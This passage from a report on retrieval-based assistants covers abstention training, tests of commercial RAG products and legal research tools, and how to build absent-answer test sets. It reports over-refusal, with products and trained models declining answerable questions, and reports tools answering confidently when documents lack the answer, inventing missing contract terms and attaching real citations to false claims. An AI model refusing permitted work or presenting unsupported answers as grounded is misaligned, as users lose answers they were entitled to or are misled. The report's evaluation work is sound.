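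The first two columns of figures in this table cover questions with ten irrelevant passages. The last column covers questions where one of the ten passages supports the answer. Over-refusal here means declining a question the model could answer from memory.

| Training | Over-refusal | Wrong answers | Right answers with a supporting passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% | 53% | 86% |
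| R-tuning | 67.8% | 20% | 79% |
| Irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 24% | 64% |
| Supporting passages | 0% | 60% | 83% |
| Supporting and irrelevant passages together | 0% | 57% | 82% |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal. Training with both kinds of passage eliminated it, but only because the model never declined at all, and more than half of its answers were wrong when no passage helped. A closed system like the parental-leave assistant should decline whenever the passages lack the answer, and by that standard R-tuning did best on the irrelevant passages.

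Every trained version gave fewer right answers than the untrained model when a supporting passage was present. Training didn't reliably improve calibration either. With only irrelevant passages, the versions trained with passages had better Brier scores than the untrained model. With a supporting passage, only the version trained solely on supporting passages beat it. R-tuning made calibration worse in both cases.

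### A reward that depends on confidence

Reinforcement learning can penalize errors without specifying in advance which questions the model should decline. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. CalibraRL adjusts these rewards according to the model's confidence and how it does on other attempts at the same question.

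For each question and its five retrieved passages, the model writes 32 replies. An answer earns

reward = 2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, and *c* is the average probability of its tokens. With 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.98 and a wrong one −1.32. With 40% confidence, they earn 0.82 and −1.08. The model therefore loses most when it is confidently wrong.

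The reward for abstaining depends on the replies that did contain an answer. From the numbers of right and wrong ones, the method calculates the probability *q* that the model would be right less than half the time when it answers this question. (It starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the right and wrong answers only, leaving out the abstentions.) Each abstention earns

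reward = 0.5(2q − 1).

Suppose that 28 of the 32 replies are abstentions and three of the other four are wrong. Then *q* is 81%, and each abstention earns 0.31. If three of the four were right, each abstention would lose 0.31, because the model could probably have answered the question.

This changes the threshold for answering. With a penalty of 1 for errors and a reward of *v* for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + *v*)/2, ignoring the small confidence term. Since *v* can range from −0.5 to 0.5, the threshold ranges from 25% on questions the model usually gets right to 75% on those it usually gets wrong. Under TruthRL, it is always 50%.

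The results for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the published scores, were:

| Method | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to decline when unsure | 27.5% | 36.6% | 51.1% | 23.8% |
| R-tuning | 22.3% | 14.0% | 49.9% | 15.9% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 68.3% | 18.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 60.9% | 15.0% |

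On Natural Questions, CalibraRL cut wrong answers by two thirds compared with the instruction alone, while correct answers fell by only one percentage point. Abstentions rose from 36% to 61%.

CalibraRL's advantage over TruthRL is less clear. Averaged over three datasets, Llama's rates of wrong and right answers were both about six points lower with CalibraRL than with TruthRL. The two methods therefore tie for Llama if a wrong answer counts against the model as much as a right answer counts in its favor, and CalibraRL is better only if wrong answers count more. Qwen2.5 7B gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones on average with CalibraRL.

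CalibraRL also reduced the average expected calibration error by 30.8%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy on HotpotQA was still about 34 points. Training on refusal examples first lowered the share of Llama's answers that were right from 68.7% to 60.1%.

To use this method, a company would need a large set of questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 questions per dataset, but a model trained on TriviaQA still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. The reward also counts an answer as right if it matches the reference, even if the passages don't support it. For a closed system, the developer would have to change that check, or the training would reward the model for answering from memory.

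### Matching the repair to the gap

| What is missing | Repair |
| --- | --- |
| A rule that nobody has written | Decide on it and add a document, with a notice in the meantime |
| The current version of a rule | Replace the document and set a review date |
| A passage that exists but doesn't reach the model | Repair the search or the way the software splits documents |
| Familiarity with a field's vocabulary or reasoning | Use a model trained for that field, and keep retrieval for the facts |
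| A public fact that the model has encoded but can't recall | Retrieve a passage that states it, or let the model think first |
| Abstention when the passages lack the answer | Add a separate gate, or use reinforcement learning if the weights are available |

Adding documents doesn't fix every gap. For example, Badhe and colleagues describe models that do worse on Indian languages written in Latin letters, as people often type them, even when the models seem to interpret the request correctly. A better model or training on such messages might fix that.

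It makes sense to fix the documents before training a model to decline. R-tuning teaches a model which questions it can't answer from memory, and Zhou and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to decline those questions even when given a passage containing the answer. A company that trained its assistant this way and only later wrote the policy for contractors in Portugal might find the assistant still saying it doesn't know.

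## How deployed systems perform in law, medicine and business

A company that buys a finished RAG product can test it by asking some questions that its documents answer and some that they don't, then counting how often the product answers each kind. The company can do this even though it usually can't change the model's weights and often can't see how the search works. Do Rosario and colleagues ran this test in August 2026 on products from CustomGPT.ai, OpenAI and Google.

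### A test of three commercial products

Each product answered the same 1,000 questions three times. The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions, which the researchers call canaries because any answer to one is a warning that the product doesn't keep to its documents. Three judge models from different companies graded the answers without being told which product had produced them, and all three agreed on 98.9% of the grades.

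| Product | Model inside | Declined, all questions | Right, of those answered | Answered when the fact was absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |

A buyer who looked only at selective accuracy would think the products were much the same, but the last column sets Gemini apart.

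OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai are too close to rank on the canaries, but they differ in over-refusal. CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times when the documents contained the answer, about 10% of such trials. The published rates imply about 2% for OpenAI, so its product recognized missing answers roughly as often while refusing far fewer questions it could have answered. In 258 of CustomGPT.ai's 289 refusals, the search had returned no sources. Gemini's search attached passages to nearly every request, and the model nearly always answered.

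GPT-5.4 answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly without documents and 94.8% inside OpenAI's product. The knowledge base was unusually favorable, though, because the researchers had built it around the questions and it held 98.2% of the answers.

### What an error costs

The researchers gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 80% confidence. They also counted any answer to a canary as wrong, even if it was true. The products didn't know about the scoring. The average scores at three penalties were:

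| Penalty for an error | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy, answering 96.8% of all questions correctly. When wrong answers are penalized, it falls behind OpenAI, and if the penalty exceeds about 5.6 points, it also falls behind CustomGPT.ai. At a penalty of 4, OpenAI's lead over CustomGPT.ai is statistically significant, but its lead over Gemini narrowly misses the significance threshold the researchers had set. The difference between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai is not statistically significant.

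These scores depend heavily on how few gaps the knowledge base had. Here are the scores at a penalty of 4, recalculated for larger shares of absent answers on the assumption that each product would keep behaving as it did:

| Questions with no answer in the documents | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8% (the actual test) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
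| 20% | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.50 |

If a fifth of the staff's questions had no answer in the documents, a product that behaved like Gemini's would score slightly worse than one that declined every question.

### Wrong answers with sources attached

Apart from the canaries, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers in about 3,000 trials and Gemini gave 70. Retrieved sources accompanied 98% of CustomGPT.ai's errors and all of Gemini's, though almost every Gemini answer had a source. OpenAI's service doesn't report this in a comparable way. An attached source shows only that the search returned something, not that the answer is right. In pilot runs, the researchers read the passages behind CustomGPT.ai's failures and found that in about a third of cases the passages contained the answer, but the product had declined to answer or got it wrong.

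The researchers sent OpenAI and Gemini a message with an instruction to rely on the knowledge base and a phrase for declining to answer. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message, yet it declined most often, which makes the main result more striking. Gemini answered nearly every canary question despite the instruction. The researchers didn't use a stricter prompt that was available, and they ran all the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

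The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published their records, and the company's product did not get the top score. They tested no private documents, and all three model makers had released newer models by October 2026.

### Legal research tools

Legal research is a harder test, because the documents include many decisions that a later court has overruled. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three retrieval-based tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research (part of Westlaw) and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They registered their 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. There were 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on a particular court or date, 30 that asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 that rested on a false premise, such as a request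 for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

People with legal training graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained anything false, or if it cited a source that didn't support it. A refusal, or a correct answer without a citation, counted as incomplete. The last column is calculated from the others:

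| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 19% | about half |

With 202 questions, the margins of error are roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. A second grader agreed with the first on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

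Ask Practical Law AI comes closest to a test of missing data. It searches only how-to articles and similar guides written by the company's lawyers, so it lacked the cases and statutes that many questions called for. It often declined to answer or gave no source, but the rest of its responses were still not reliable.

Working without documents, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on the law and technology site LLRX. The comparison somewhat favors the legal tools because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

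Magesh and colleagues then compared each hallucinated response with the list of documents that the tool had retrieved, to work out what went wrong. One response could have several causes:

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (wrong court, wrong law or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
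| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Most of Lexis+ AI's errors came from retrieving the wrong text, while most of those from Westlaw's tool came from misreading relevant text. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, a different concept with a similar name. Westlaw's tool cited a relevant decision about the online game Second Life, but attributed a policy to the court that was the defendant's according to the passage. The researchers couldn't see exactly which pieces of text each model received, so some apparent misreadings may have been caused by documents being split badly.

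False premises caused few of these errors, and the tools were most accurate on the 22 questions that contained them. LLRX's article nonetheless calls agreeing with a mistaken user one of the most dangerous patterns.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law removes the citation that would have led a lawyer to the error.

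### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool, AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law wasn't intended for researching cases and statutes, and the researchers said the company had denied their repeated requests for access to AI-Assisted Research (LawNext, 2024). They later added that tool, and it had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

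Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees. Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and don't offer their rates as estimates for everyday use. But Thomson Reuters hasn't published its test data, so nobody outside the company can check the 90% figure.

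LexisNexis promised only that every linked citation is free of hallucination, rather than perfection, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it kept that promise in one sense, because it linked to a real case. But Wilgarten is fictional, and a different judge wrote the opinion.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. In April 2026, a US appeals court criticized a lawyer over a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. The court found that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments (quoted in LLRX).

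### Later legal tests

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave ChatGPT and three specialized tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, about 200 research questions from law firms. All four scored 78–81% on accuracy. Their overall scores, which also covered citations and presentation, were 74–78%, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers without AI. Retrieval was easier because the questions stated which jurisdiction to search. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part.

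On eight questions, ChatGPT reported that it couldn't locate the right documents. It then often answered from memory, and the graders gave some of these answers partial credit. Answers from memory are grounding violations by the standard of a closed system, but these were much milder than Gemini's because the user learned that the source was missing.

Retrieval tools' errors should also be compared with the errors people make without them. LLRX describes a trial with 127 law students in which those who used Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool, worked faster than those who used no AI and produced about as many hallucinations. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced more false material. The same article describes a test of AI products for company lawyers. When a term was missing from a document, such as a blacked-out limit on liability, the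 AI made one up.

Westlaw and Lexis did worst on questions about many states at once. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance to the two companies' 50-state survey tools. Westlaw's tool was right on 58% and Lexis's on 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, while Lexis's tool found only 29% of the laws.

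One question was whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes for 20 states, in some cases because it had found a law on deductions for child support instead. The Lexis tool tended to omit states that do have such a law. Because it lists only the states that have one, users can't tell whether a missing state has no such law or the search failed to find it. In a check of 24 answers, asking about three states at a time instead of all 50 changed half of them and raised accuracy from 66% to 83%.

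Some of the researchers had built a competing tool, STARA, which got 83% right. They reviewed its 181 apparent false alarms and found that 135 were real laws that the government lawyers behind the answer key had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, so the published gap is too wide. STARA would probably still lead, because only five of 47 sampled Westlaw apparent false alarms were real laws.

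### When the right authority is missing

Unlike these legal studies, one by Demir in October 2026 removed the correct answer on purpose. It used 5,314 multiple-choice questions drawn from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites a case and asks which of five holdings (the rulings that cases stand for) the court gave for that case. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the questions, and added the option "none of these" to every question.

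The test covered six ordinary language models and four decision models, which don't write text but return a probability for each option. The results for six of the ten were:

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
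| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Even when "none of these" was an option, most models chose a wrong holding more than half the time. Jev made this mistake least often, but it also chose "none of these" for a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. These are mostly small, cheap models, and Demir ran the language models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest current models might well do better. The test also involved no search, so it covers only one step of a legal product, which is recognizing that the right holding is not among the candidates.

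When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. Unnecessary referrals to a person, meaning those made when the right holding was present, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more referrals. A law firm would probably accept the extra referrals, since each takes a few minutes and a wrong citation can lead to a court sanction. The second model added about 1% to the cost.

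### Medicine

There is less evidence on finished products in medicine. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which frontier models hallucinated in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks while expressing high confidence, and another in which models hallucinated more about rare conditions. Neither result shows how a system with retrieval would perform.

Comparing accuracy with and without documents doesn't show whether the passages lacked the needed evidence or the model misused evidence it had. In the exam test of Gemma described earlier, the model lost almost as many right answers as it gained when given passages, and either problem could explain why the net gain was small. Missing evidence calls for a better knowledge base or search, while misused evidence calls for a better model.

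To separate missing evidence from misused evidence, a clinician, or a sufficiency rater checked by one, would have to label each set of passages as sufficient or insufficient before seeing any answers. Errors with insufficient passages would then count as missing evidence, and errors with sufficient passages as misused evidence. Spoiled answers would need a separate count in each group. None of the medical studies discussed here did this for a product in clinical use, so the legal table of causes is the closest available guide.

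### Building a test set of absent-answer questions

Do Rosario and colleagues found their canaries by accident, but a company can build a larger set on purpose, in a copy of its knowledge base:

1. Collect questions that staff really ask and that the documents answer.
2. For half of them, delete every passage that states the answer.
3. Search for each deleted answer again, under other names, and have someone read the top results.
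4. Keep the near misses. If a question has none, add a similar document, such as the same policy for another country.
5. Include some questions that the documents never answered, such as the one about contractors in Portugal.
6. Leave the other half of the questions answerable, to measure over-refusal.

The third step matters because even a carefully prepared answer key can be wrong. In the test of state laws, government lawyers spent months on the answer key and still recorded 135 existing laws as absent. A company that made the same mistake would mark its assistant down for correct answers. Demir's method can automate the fourth step by choosing the replacement with the most similar wording, up to a limit that excludes near-copies of the right answer.

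The graders also need a rule for partial answers. "I found no policy for Portugal, but contractors in Spain get 30 days" should count as declining, but "30 days" alone should not.

The number of questions determines how much the result can tell the company. If the product answers a share *p* of *n* absent-answer questions, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for its true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

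where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For two possible results, the ranges are:

| Absent-answer questions | Product answers 10% of them | Product answers none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3–30% | 0–16% |
| 50 | 4–21% | 0–7% |
| 100 | 6–17% | 0–4% |
| 200 | 7–15% | 0–2% |
| 400 | 7–13% | 0–1% |

A company needs only 20 questions to identify a product that answers nearly everything, but about 200 per product to tell a rate of 10% from one of 20%. It can use fewer if it gives both products the same questions and compares the results question by question. Suppose that on 100 questions the old version answers 14 that the new one declines, and the new one answers 4 that the old one declines. An exact McNemar test, which uses only those 18 questions, gives a probability of about 3% that a difference this large would arise by chance.

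Repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one. Do Rosario and colleagues treated their 54 trials as independent, which gave CustomGPT.ai a confidence interval of 9–29%. But the number of canaries a product answered hardly changed between repeats, so the real sample is close to 18 questions. With 3 of 18 answered, the interval is 6–39%. Gemini answered 18 of 18, so its interval would be 82–100%, which still doesn't overlap with CustomGPT.ai's. Similarly, ten questions about the same missing leave policy provide little more information than one.
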